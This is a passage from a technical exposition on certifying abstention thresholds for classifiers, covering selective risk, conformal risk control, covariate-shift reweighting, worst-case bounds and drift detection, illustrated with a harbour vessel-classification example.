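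Suppose the fourth threshold on the list is the first whose true risk exceeds the target. The search stops at the first threshold that fails its test, so the station can choose a threshold that is too risky only if the fourth one passes. The chance of that is at most $\delta$, however many thresholds come later. Each test can therefore use the full error level $\delta$, and the guarantee holds even if selective risk doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises.

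Starting with the strictest threshold can end the search immediately. If that threshold accepts only 20 calibration images, all labelled correctly, a true risk of 5 percent would still produce this result with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent. That is above 10 percent, so the threshold fails for lack of examples. The station then never tests the looser threshold that accepts 200 images with three errors, which would have passed easily. In Balaji's setting, a search that began with nine accepted answers could not certify any target below 23 percent at 90 percent confidence.

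His solution is to take the candidate thresholds from the training data and start with one that should accept enough images to pass. He aims for a multiple of the smallest set that can pass with no errors. For a harbour station with 500 calibration images and a 5 percent target, that smallest set is 45 images, and three times that is 135, or 27 percent of the total. If the candidates accept 2 percent, 4 percent and so on, the first test is at 28 percent, or about 140 images, and the threshold passes with up to three errors.

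The multiple matters because a search that begins with exactly 45 images fails if the classifier gets even one of them wrong. Balaji chooses the multiple by simulation before using any calibration labels. He tested the method on language models solving school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems for each model and a target error rate three-quarters of the model's ordinary one. Average coverage was 16 percent, compared with 5 percent for the method that divides $\delta$ among up to 20 thresholds. Testing only the first threshold gave 10 percent, so both the better starting point and the later steps contributed to the gain.

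### When no threshold passes

If no threshold passes, the guarantee still holds, but the certificate is empty and the station has to refuse every image. This happened with the smaller model in *SHIFT-JEV* at a 5 percent target.

Empty certificates also change what the confidence level means for a station that does get a threshold. Let $P_{\text{issue}}$ be the chance that a calibration sample yields any threshold at all. Balaji shows that the chance that an issued threshold exceeds its target is at most

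$$\frac{\delta}{P_{\text{issue}}},$$

or 1 if the ratio is larger. At 90 percent confidence, a procedure that issues a threshold for one sample in five may be wrong half the time it does so. If it issues one for fewer than one sample in ten, every issued threshold could be too risky without violating the guarantee, because the empty results count as successes.

Something close to this happened in Balaji's simulations, where he knew the true risk. In one setting, with 78 calibration examples, the method that divides $\delta$ issued a threshold for only 0.4 percent of samples, and 69 percent of those thresholds had a true risk above the target. The excess was usually small. Its median in most settings was 4 to 12 percent of the target, so with a target of 5 percent the true risk would have been 5.2 to 5.6 percent. But a station that drew a fresh sample for each attempt and got a threshold only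 on the fifth could not treat that threshold as 90 percent reliable.

More labels help only if the score ranks errors reasonably well. Balaji simulated a classifier with a 16 percent error rate without abstention and a target of 12 percent. When a random right answer outscored a random wrong one 76 percent of the time, the fixed-order method issued a threshold for most calibration sets of about 200 examples and covered half the inputs with about 500. When the right answer scored higher only 66 percent of the time, coverage was below half even with 3,000 examples.

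### Errors per image and errors per answer

Conformal risk control is another way to choose a threshold, and it limits an average loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates the original method for a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold rises. Given $n$ calibration images with losses $\ell_i(\theta)$, it chooses the lowest threshold $\theta$ at which

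$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) \le \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The last term allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. Here the loss is 1 for a silent error and 0 for a correct answer or a refusal. With 999 calibration images and a limit of 2 percent, the station can allow at most 19 silent errors, because one more on the next image would make 20 in 1,000, which is the limit. The chance of a silent error on the next image is then at most 2 percent. This bound holds on average over possible calibration samples, whereas a certified threshold gives a stated confidence that the risk is under the target for the sample the station actually drew.

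The method works for silent errors per image because raising the threshold can turn a silent error into a refusal but cannot turn a refusal into a silent error. The rate of silent errors per image is called the generalised risk. Dividing it by coverage gives the selective risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong. If the station answers 200 of 1,000 images and gets 20 wrong, the generalised risk is 2 percent, coverage is 20 percent and the selective risk is 10 percent. Unlike generalised risk, selective risk can rise with the threshold, as it did for the blond men in CelebA.

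Several papers from 2025 and 2026 get rid of the division. Let $A$ be 1 if the station answers an image and 0 if it refuses, and let $W$ be 1 if the classifier's label is wrong. As long as the station answers something, selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$E[A(W-\alpha)] \le 0.$$

At a target error rate of 5 percent, each wrong answer adds 0.95 to the total, each right answer subtracts 0.05, and a refusal adds nothing. The total stays at or below zero only if there are at least 19 right answers for every wrong one. *LEC* (2025) uses this constraint to decide when a model should answer a question or pass it on, and *SCOPE* (2026) uses it for language models that judge which of two answers is better.

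The new expression is easier to average, but it still doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. When the station starts refusing an image that it used to label correctly, it loses the 0.05 that the image subtracted, and the total goes up. Angelopoulos notes that conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly with a loss like this. He therefore adds an allowance for how much the threshold depends on any one calibration image:

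$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one of the $n+1$ images is left out. $K$ tends to be small if the error rate crosses the target once and then keeps falling, and large if the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the curve. With 999 calibration images, a target of 5 percent and an average $K$ of 5, the allowance is just under one percentage point. Angelopoulos suggests estimating $K$ by resampling the calibration data, so in practice the allowance is also an estimate.

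His final result adds $\beta$ directly to the target for selective risk. But his proof averages the loss over all images, so converting it to an error rate among answered images seems to require dividing $\beta$ by coverage. The allowance in the example would then be nearly two percentage points at 50 percent coverage and nearly five at 20 percent.

The same problem may affect *LEC* and *SCOPE*, which justify their thresholds by treating the calibration inputs and the next input symmetrically. *SCOPE* replaces the expected loss on the next input with the average loss over all $n+1$ inputs at the same threshold. But the threshold depends only on the $n$ calibration inputs, so swapping one of them with the next input can change it. This is harmless when the loss falls steadily. For selective risk, Angelopoulos's analysis suggests that symmetry alone isn't enough to justify the threshold, although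 the effect should be small with a large calibration set and a good ranking.

### Set coverage

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction, which gives a set of candidate labels instead of just one. For a blurred image, the set might contain both "ferry" and "cargo ship". Set coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct label, and a common target is 90 percent.

A station could use such sets to decide when to abstain, answering only when the set contains one label. The error rate among its answers could still be far above 10 percent. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 500 get a single label, and 100 of those labels are wrong. The other 500 get larger sets that all contain the correct label. The sets contain the correct label for 900 of the 1,000 images, so coverage is 90 percent, but the station answers only the 500 images with a single label and gets 20 percent of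 them wrong.

### Exchangeability

All these guarantees assume that the images in deployment come from the same population as the calibration images. Conformal methods need exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and deployment images together would not change their joint distribution. The binomial bound uses the stronger assumption that all the images are independent draws from one population. Neither assumption requires a good classifier or a calibrated score, and neither holds in general after the weather, the traffic or the sensor changes.

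In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They trained a readable rule-based classifier on seven tabular datasets and built conformal sets with a target coverage of 90 percent. They then added random noise to every input variable, with the same standard deviation as that variable had in the training data. Accuracy fell to 50.2 percent and set coverage fell from about 90 to 55.0 percent, but the average set still contained only 1.09 labels.

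Since the sets hardly grew, the refusal rate at a station that refuses images with more than one candidate label would have given little warning of the errors. If none of the sets were empty, more than nine in ten contained a single label, and about four in ten or more of those labels were wrong. This resembles Case B.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also built sets from their classifier's own measure of how plausible each label was. Under the same noise, these sets grew from an average of 1.35 labels to 4.10, and their coverage was 77.3 percent. That is much better than 55 percent but well short of the guaranteed 90, so the guarantee failed even with a score that responded to the change. Coverage also fell short under a milder change, in which they trained on the lower half of one variable's range and tested on the upper half. It was 66.7 percent with the ordinary sets and 69.7 percent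 with the plausibility sets.

Balaji's results directly concern selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. He set thresholds on the school mathematics problems, with each model's error rate there without abstention as the target, and applied them unchanged to other reasoning tasks. Selective risk exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the model's error rate without abstention on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. In the median combination, selective risk was 94 percent of the model's error rate without abstention, so abstaining barely reduced errors among the answers given.

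Exchangeability can also fail when the environment stays the same but the station changes how it selects images. Suppose the station sets its threshold on single camera frames, then starts taking 32 frames of each vessel and labelling only the one with the highest confidence. The classifier will be confidently wrong more often on the selected frames than on the calibration frames. Balaji tested the equivalent with language models, keeping the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each problem. For one model and score, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 87 to 152 percent of the target, although for another it hardly changed. Selecting the calibration answers in the same way restores the guarantee, but coverage then fell to 0.5 percent or less in three of the four main cases.

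Even when exchangeability holds, a guarantee on selective risk does not ensure any minimum coverage. With thresholds set for a 2 percent risk target, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifiers answered 85 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images but only 21 percent of those in CIFAR-100. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call a certificate "vacuously safe" if it meets its target by refusing nearly everything, and they study what is needed to guarantee minimum coverage as well when conditions shift.

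## Guarantees that hold under shift and what they assume

If labels may relate to images in any new way, a method can guarantee a low selective risk only by refusing every image. The fishing boats whose radar reflectors give them the echo of a cargo ship are an example. The station's calibration labels date from before the change, so without new labels its data would be the same with the reflectors as without them. A procedure that issues a threshold when nothing has changed would therefore issue the same threshold after the change, when many of the classifier's answers are wrong.

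Any guarantee under shift depends on an assumption about how the new conditions can differ from the old ones. Most methods assume covariate shift, in which only the mix of images changes. They also assume overlap, which means that every kind of image in deployment had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If a station's calibration images were all taken in daytime, they provide no evidence about its errors at night, even if the ships and labels stay the same.

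### Reweighting the calibration images

Under these two assumptions, the station can make its old images stand in for the new ones by counting some of them more heavily. The weight of an image is its density ratio,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is how many times more often it occurs in deployment than in the calibration data. A weighted average over the old population equals a plain average over the new one, so at a fixed threshold

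$$\text{new coverage} = E_{\text{old}}[w\,g], \qquad \text{new selective risk} = \frac{E_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell\,g]}{E_{\text{old}}[w\,g]},$$

where $g$ is 1 for an answer and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label.

Suppose the station has 900 calibration images taken by day and 100 taken at night, but only 20 percent of its winter images were taken by day. Each day image gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each night image gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The threshold accepts 90 percent of day images, with an error rate of 1 percent, and 60 percent of night images, with an error rate of 12 percent.

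| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Expected errors among the accepted | 8.1 | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| Weighted images | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weighted accepted | 180 | 480 | 660 |
| Weighted errors | 1.8 | 57.6 | 59.4 |

Expected selective risk rises from 1.8 percent (15.3/870) to 9.0 percent (59.4/660), and coverage falls from 87 to 66 percent. The station can calculate these figures without labelling any winter images.

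The estimate is much less precise than 1,000 labels would suggest. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{6{,}444} \approx 155.$$

One more error at night raises the estimated risk by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for one more error by day. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on about seven errors among 60 night images, and its standard error is about three percentage points. Although the estimate is below 10 percent, the station could not certify a 10 percent target with these data.

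The effective sample size also depends on which images the threshold accepts. If a stricter threshold accepted only the 810 day images, they would all have equal weight and count as 810 images, even though the effective sample size of the whole calibration set would still be 155. In 640 simulated problems, Liu and colleagues found that the number of labels needed for a certificate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the accepted inputs and a correlation of 0.03 with the overall effective sample size. In a second set of simulations, the correlation with the accepted-input measure was only 0.50, partly because many problems hit a cap on the sample size.

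A station could cap the large weights to make the estimate steadier. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that this generally introduces bias. With the night weight capped at 4, the effective sample size rises from 155 to 219, but the estimated selective risk falls from 9.0 to 7.3 percent, which is too low.

### When the new nights differ from the old ones

The weights in the example correct for a change in how often night images occur, but not for a change in conditions at night. Suppose half of the accepted night images in the calibration data came from clear nights, where the error rate was 4 percent, and half from foggy nights, where it was 20 percent. If every winter night is foggy and the threshold accepts the same share of images, the true selective risk is 14.8 percent, but the weighted estimate is still 9.0 percent.

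The station could fix this by weighting clear and foggy nights separately, if it can tell them apart. If it records only "night", no choice of weights will help. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves the same point with two inputs that a coarse description merges into one. The relation between each input and its outcome stays fixed, but the relation between the merged category and the outcome changes when the proportions of the two inputs change.

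Even detailed weights fail if the winter nights contain something new. Suppose ships adopt new deck lighting that makes the classifier wrong on 30 percent of accepted night images, which raises the true selective risk to 22 percent. If the lighting changes how the images look, the station has no similar old images to weight more heavily. If the images look the same as before, the density ratio doesn't change and the estimate stays at 9.0 percent.

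### Estimating the density ratio

A station rarely knows the density ratio exactly, but it can estimate the ratio from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell calibration images from deployment images, using equal numbers of both. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) points out that any classifier that outputs probabilities will work. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from deployment, the estimated weight is $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$. In the example, the correct probabilities are 0.89 for night images and 0.18 for day images, which give weights of 8 and 0.22.

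Errors in these weights cause errors in the risk estimate. If the station calculates the weights as if 60 percent of winter images were taken at night, but the true figure is 80 percent, it will estimate a selective risk of 6.5 percent instead of 9.0 percent.

A likelihood ratio is easy to estimate from counts of day and night images but hard to estimate for whole images. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) write in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* that estimating it can be prohibitive. A network trained to estimate the ratio might learn to recognise every new image by a speck on the camera lens. It would then give every calibration image a weight near zero, although the speck has no effect on the classifier's errors. Their method avoids estimating the full ratio, and they prove that it reaches the intended set coverage up to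 a small error term. They tested it on an image task, among others.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known guarantee of this kind in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Ordinary conformal prediction measures how badly each calibration image's true label fits, and sets a cut-off that enough of those labels meet. The candidate set for a new image contains every label that meets the cut-off. The weighted version counts each calibration image by its density ratio. It also counts the new image itself, as though its true label fitted infinitely badly, with a share of

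$$\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)}.$$

If this share is larger than the permitted failure rate, no cut-off is high enough and the set has to contain every label, which a station would treat as a refusal. In the example, a night image has a share of 8/1,008, or 0.8 percent, which is small enough. If only ten of the 1,000 images were night images, each would have a weight of 80 and a new night image would have a share of 7.4 percent. Set coverage of 95 percent permits a failure rate of only 5 percent, so the station would have to refuse every night image.

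If covariate shift and overlap hold and the density ratio is exact, the sets contain the new population's true labels at least as often as intended. As without shift, this guarantee holds on average over calibration samples and doesn't limit the error rate among the station's answers.

Large weights make calibration less accurate whatever method the station uses. Pournaderi shows that the error from calibrating on $n$ examples is of order $\sqrt{E_{\text{old}}[w^2]/n}$, and that no method of choosing a cut-off for a fixed score can do better on every problem. In the day-and-night example, $E_{\text{old}}[w^2]$ is 6.44, which again gives an effective sample size of 155.

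The effective sample size shrinks quickly as more features change. If 24 independent, normally distributed features each move by half a standard deviation, the effective sample size is about 400 times smaller than the actual one. For 1,000 calibration images, it would be two or three.

### Limits on selective risk

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, apply the weights to Learn then Test, which certifies thresholds by testing them in turn. They multiply each calibration loss by its density ratio before testing whether the risk is too high. Their result covers risks averaged over a selected group. Liu and colleagues note that if this group is the accepted inputs, the result limits selective risk with a stated confidence. This guarantee requires covariate shift and accurate weights. If the weights are estimated, it assumes a level of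 accuracy that the station would have to justify separately.

The alternative is rejection sampling, which discards calibration images until the rest match the new mix. In the example, the station would keep all 100 night images and about 25 of the 900 day images, leaving 125. Weighting keeps all 1,000. Almeida and colleagues compared the two approaches on a synthetic fraud-detection task and an image task, and weighting was consistently less conservative. On the fraud task, it missed fewer frauds for the same limit on false alarms.

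Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, take a different approach, which they call SCoRE. For each new image, SCoRE computes a non-negative number $e$, called an e-value, from the calibration data. Let $L$ be 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The station doesn't know $L$, but the construction ensures that $E[L\,e] \le 1$ in the new population. The station answers if $e \ge 1/\alpha$. Every answered image then has $\alpha e \ge 1$, so

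$$E[L \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer}\}] \le \alpha\,E[L\,e] \le \alpha.$$

This limits generalised risk, the number of silent errors per image. For an image that passes the threshold, the e-value is roughly the total weight of all images divided by the weight of the silent errors, counting the new image as one of those errors. For a night image in the example, that is 1,008/67.4, or about 15, which would be high enough for any limit above 6.7 percent.

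To limit errors among the answers, SCoRE processes a batch of $m$ images together. It finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ images have an e-value of $m/(\alpha k)$ or more, and answers those images. The share of errors among the answers is then at most $\alpha$ on average over batches.

A batch with no answers counts as having no errors, so this average can understate the error rate among the answers given. If the station answers nothing in half of its batches and gets 10 percent of its answers wrong in each of the others, the average is 5 percent. The guarantee also averages over calibration samples, whereas *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a weighted bound that holds, with a stated probability, for the particular sample a station has.

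SCoRE's guarantees hold for any sample size if the density ratio is exact. With an estimated ratio, they hold only in the limit, as the estimate approaches the true ratio. For a modified version, it is enough that either the estimated ratio or a separate model of the classifier's errors becomes accurate as the data grow.

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE with estimated weights on four sets of potential drugs, and the losses from its errors generally stayed within the limits. But the shift was mild. They made molecules with a molecular weight far from 400 more common in the test data, but the most favoured molecule was less than twice as likely to be chosen as the least favoured. Such a shift can reduce the effective sample size by at most about 11 percent, compared with 84 percent in the day-and-night example. Losses also stayed within the limits in simulations with more complicated shifts, but in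 the strongest of those with bounded weights, the weights differed by a factor of only about six. These tests are therefore weak evidence about a station whose weights differ by a factor of 36.

### A separate threshold for each condition

A station that can detect whether an image was taken by day or night may not need a density ratio. It can certify one threshold on its day images and another on its night images. If selective risk is at most 5 percent in each condition, it is at most 5 percent in any mixture of them, because the overall risk is a weighted average of the two. Coverage will still change with the mixture.

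The method requires enough labels in every condition. To have 90 percent confidence in both thresholds together, the station can use 95 percent for each. A 5 percent error target then requires at least 59 accepted images per condition, even if none are errors. The threshold in the example would fail because it accepts 60 night images with about seven errors. A stricter threshold that accepted 30 percent of night images would need about 200 labelled night images, even with no errors among those it accepted. With 24 combinations of light, weather and camera, keeping 90 percent confidence overall would require at least 107 error-free accepted images for each combination. The station has to refuse all images from any condition in which no threshold passes.

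This approach assumes that the mix of images within each condition stays the same, so it fails if "night" covers both clear and foggy nights and their proportions change. Dividing the conditions more finely reduces this risk but requires more labels.

### Worst-case bounds

If the station knows only a range for the new mix, it can plan for the worst case. Suppose night images could make up 10 to 80 percent of the total. Since night answers are wrong more often than day answers, selective risk is highest at 80 percent night images, where it reaches 9.0 percent. If the mix could be anything, the highest risk is 12 percent, the rate for night images alone. This again assumes that each condition stays the same, and a real bound would need a margin because the night error rate is estimated from a small number of errors.

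A broader assumption lists no conditions and requires only that no image become more than $B$ times as common. It gives much less protection than it appears to. In the example's calibration data, 1.53 percent of all images are silent errors and 13 percent are refusals. If the image alone determines whether the classifier labels it correctly, the worst shift makes both groups as common as possible, because more refusals leave fewer correct answers and so raise the error rate among answered images.

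| Largest permitted increase in any image's frequency | Worst possible selective risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| 2 times | 4.1% |
| 4 times | 12.8% |
| 8 times | 100% |

At a factor of eight, the new population could consist entirely of silent errors and refusals. Such a shift is very unlikely, but a bound that covers every possible shift must allow for it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a method that allowed for the worst case in this way never produced a certificate.

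Worst-case bounds can also allow for some change in the relation between images and labels. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats this change separately from covariate shift. It places no limit on how the mix of inputs changes, but assumes that the distribution of labels for a given input stays within a chosen distance of the old one. If that distance lets the chance of an error on any image rise by at most three percentage points, the station's expected risk of 9.0 percent could rise to 12.0 percent at worst. The distance is hard to justify, because unlabelled images contain no evidence that three points is enough, and the radar reflectors could cause a much larger change.

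### Certifying coverage as well as risk

In *Certify or Refuse*, a preprint from August 2026, Liu and colleagues study thresholds that must meet both a target risk and a coverage floor, which is the minimum share of inputs the system must answer. Their procedure either certifies, with a stated confidence, that a threshold meets both requirements under covariate shift, or certifies none.

To check the error rate, the station needs labels, which it has only for the old images, so it reweights those. To check coverage, it only needs to count how many new images pass the threshold. If 660 of 1,000 unlabelled winter images pass, the station can be confident that coverage is above 60 percent.

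Let $n$ be the number of labelled old examples, $m$ the number of unlabelled new ones and $\beta$ the coverage floor. The slack $s$ is the gap between the floor and the highest coverage that any rule could reach at the target risk. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the smallest slack at which a certificate is possible is

$$s \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{m}},$$

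where $\kappa$ is the amount by which the error rate exceeds the target on the last images that could be accepted. Suppose the highest achievable coverage is 64 percent. A floor of 60 percent leaves a slack of four points. Raising the floor to 62 percent halves the slack and requires about four times as many examples of both kinds. Extra unlabelled images can't make up for a shortage of labels, because they reduce only the second term. In one set of simulations, the number of labels needed grew almost exactly with the inverse square of the slack, as the formula predicts.

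This formula needs either exact weights or a restriction on which weights are possible. Liu and colleagues prove that if the station knows only that no image becomes more than $B$ times as common, where $B$ is at least 2, no valid procedure can reliably issue certificates wherever they would be correct, however many examples it has. Their proof holds even with a slack of 25 percentage points.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on half of all images, in no visible pattern, and the images are so varied that none appears in two samples. The new population might consist only of images the classifier gets right, or only of images it gets wrong. In both cases, the images that remain are twice as common as before. The station also sees the same data in both cases, with a 50 percent error rate on the old images and new images that look like a random selection of the old. If it certified a threshold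 in the first case, it would also do so in the second, where every answer is wrong.

The preprint's practical method makes certification possible by assuming that the inputs fall into groups fixed in advance and that the density ratio is constant within each group. It estimates the ratios from one part of the data, tests risk and coverage on the rest, and adds a margin for errors in the ratios.

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, usually with 1,000 runs in each. It issued certificates in 583 settings with exact weights and in 8 with estimated weights, and none of the certificates was wrong. The figure of 583 somewhat overstates how often the procedure issued certificates, because in 151 of those settings fewer than 47 runs produced one.

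In the preprint's experiments, weighted conformal prediction also issued certificates in 40 settings and violated the joint requirement in all of them. These violations don't contradict the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues, which guarantees neither a limit on selective risk nor a minimum coverage. A simple method that made no allowance for error in its estimates issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and in 662 of them it failed too often for chance to explain.

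The procedure needed far more examples when it had to estimate the weights. In one setting, the version with exact weights first issued certificates at 4,096 examples and issued them every time at 16,384, while the version with estimated weights needed 524,288 and 1,048,576 examples to reach the same points. According to the preprint, the two versions also differ in other ways, so the whole increase can't be attributed to estimating the weights. Success also depended on the number of groups: with about a million examples, the procedure always issued a certificate for four groups, 72 percent of the time for eight, and never for 16 or more.

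The one test on real data used language models answering questions about news articles, with calibration on questions about Wikipedia passages. The target was an error rate of at most 10 percent with at least 60 percent of questions answered. The procedure issued no certificates in 2,000 runs. A later check against the correct answers suggested that, at that error rate, one model could answer at most about 5 percent of questions and the other about 21 percent, so issuing no certificates was correct. But the procedure issued certificates in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, so it might have issued none here even if the target had been achievable.

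The procedure also makes a serious assumption, that the mix of inputs within each group stays the same. When Liu and colleagues deliberately made error-prone inputs more common within a group, the procedure issued false certificates and could not detect the problem. At the harbour, the equivalent would be treating all nights as one group when the new nights are foggier.

### How often weighted methods refuse

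*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) measures how many refusals such methods can cause. It compares 12 methods that give a range around a predicted number, such as the strength of concrete or the output of a power plant. The ranges should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. In a soft shift, the new data contain more values from one end of a variable's range but still overlap the old data. In a hard shift, the new data in five of the seven datasets do not overlap the old, for example because the new concrete is older than any in the training data. Of the other two datasets, one introduces a new type of engine fault and the other follows an air-quality sensor from autumn into winter.

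Under hard shift, 11 of the methods always gave a finite range, and on average these ranges contained the true value only 40 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the method. The remaining method, a form of weighted conformal prediction, abstained on 85 percent of points, and its ranges for the rest contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time. It abstained on 98 percent of points in the five datasets without overlap, which implies that it abstained on roughly half the points in the other two.

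Most of these refusals were justified, because the old data contained nothing comparable to the new points. But on the concrete data, the method's ranges contained the true value for only 67 percent of the few points it didn't refuse. An operator who saw it refuse 98 percent of inputs would have been wrong to assume that the remaining 2 percent were reliable. The method also can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

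Lawal and colleagues found that the method abstained just as often with exact weights, and they attribute this to small effective sample sizes. Pournaderi found something similar in a simulation that used exact weights and 500 calibration examples, which the shift reduced to an effective sample size of about one. The weighted method gave a range that included every possible number for 38 percent of new inputs.

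Some of the unlimited ranges may be avoidable, because a shift in a feature makes the weights more uneven even when that feature has no effect on the outcome. In Pournaderi's simulation, computing the weights from a one-dimensional summary of the inputs cut the share of unlimited ranges from 38 to 8 percent, and the ranges contained the true value 92 percent of the time against a target of 90. At the harbour, the station could leave water colour out of the summary if it had no effect on errors. But if the summary leaves out something that does affect them, such as fog, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the relation between summary and outcome has changed.

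### Answering when the inputs can be anything

Weights are useless for inputs unlike any in the old data, but another line of theory allows them. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) let the new inputs come from any source, including an adversary. Their algorithm receives labelled old inputs and a batch of unlabelled new ones, and may refuse any of the new ones. It works roughly as follows:

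1. Train a classifier on the labelled old inputs.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with it on almost all old inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. Refuse the new inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier exists.

The method assumes that some classifier of this type labels every input correctly, old or new. That perfect classifier must agree with the trained one on almost all old inputs. If the two disagreed on many of the remaining new inputs, the search would have found the perfect classifier or one like it. The trained classifier can therefore be wrong on only a few of the remaining inputs.

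The algorithm guarantees that silent errors are a small share of all new inputs, and that it would refuse only a small share of inputs from the old population. It sets no general limit on refusals among the new inputs. No image is more than eight times as common in the harbour's winter mix as in its old mix, so if the algorithm would refuse at most 1 percent of images from the old mix, it would refuse at most 8 percent from the winter mix. If the new images were unlike any of the old ones, it could refuse them all. The error guarantee limits errors as a share of all new inputs, so the error rate among the inputs the algorithm answers can be higher.

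*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade, 2021) shows how to achieve the same kind of guarantee with a less demanding training procedure, which only has to handle noise in one of two classes. Liu and colleagues describe this as the closest work to their own impossibility result. The two don't conflict, because Goldwasser, Kalai and their colleagues assume that the correct labels follow a fairly simple rule, which excludes cases where the classifier's errors have no visible pattern.

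This assumption is hard to defend for a modern image network. Such networks are so flexible that, for almost any unfamiliar image, another network could probably fit the old data equally well and give a different label. The algorithm would then abstain on nearly every image unless it had an enormous number of labeled examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover an uncrewed survey vessel, for which none of the known labels is correct, or fishing boats whose new reflectors have changed which label an echo indicates.

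## Noticing drift and resetting the threshold after deployment

Once a classifier is deployed, its abstention rate is easy to monitor because the system records every abstention, and counting them doesn't require true labels. The error rate among its answers is harder to monitor because someone has to check labels the system has already released.

### Watching the refusal rate

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the refusal rate into a test for drift. Before deployment, the station prepares ten thresholds:

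1. Collect unlabelled images from the old conditions and sort them by confidence.
2. Choose ten target coverages, spread evenly from 10 percent to just under 100 percent.
3. For each target, search for a threshold and compute a lower bound $b_j$ on its coverage, with 99 percent confidence. The calculation resembles the binomial one for certifying a threshold, but it counts accepted images instead of errors.

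In service, the station applies all ten thresholds to each window of recent images:

4. Measure the share $\hat c_j$ of the window that passes each threshold.
5. Average the shortfalls, counting zero wherever coverage is above its bound:

$$V = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max(0,\, b_j - \hat c_j).$$

6. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds that $V$ is significantly above zero.

The t-test treats the ten accept-or-refuse decisions on one image as independent observations, although they are strongly correlated, so its stated false-alarm rate may not hold. The paper's main comparisons don't depend on that rate, because they measure how well each method separates shifted windows from unshifted ones across all alarm levels.

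In those comparisons, the source images came from ImageNet, and the shifts included noise, rotation and photographs of unfamiliar objects. With windows of 50 images and a standard network, ResNet50, the method rated a random shifted window as more suspicious than a random unshifted one 95 percent of the time. The best alternative, at 87 percent, applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to the network's class probabilities. With 500 images or more, that test was also nearly perfect.

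It helps to monitor several thresholds because a lenient one alone can miss a shift. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues fed the network 1,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects, coverage stayed above its bound at the lenient 90 percent threshold but fell below it at lower target coverages, with the largest shortfall near 40 percent. The test also checks only for drops in coverage, so it would miss a shift that made the classifier more confident.

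### A small fall in coverage can hide a large rise in errors

In Case B, the invented example of confident mistakes, coverage falls from 83 to 78 percent while selective risk rises from 2.4 to 30.8 percent. The standard error of coverage in a window of $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{n}}.$$

With 100 images, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the fall is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall that large in about one window in eleven. With 1,000 images, the fall is about four standard errors, and the station can be confident that something has changed.

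The refusal rate still doesn't show how bad the change is. Suppose a slightly dimmer camera lowers some scores and changes no labels, so that the classifier refuses 50 more images per 1,000. Coverage again falls from 83 to 78 percent, but the 20 silent errors per 1,000 images can't increase, so selective risk is at most 2.6 percent. The refusal rate is the same as in Case B, where about 240 of the 780 answers are wrong. A larger window would measure the fall in coverage more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

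The ten-threshold test has the same limitation. With 1,000 calibration images, the bound at this threshold would be about 79 percent, so Case B would count as one point short there. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note that a bound on selective risk could also be used to detect shifts but would require labels.

### Counting predicted labels

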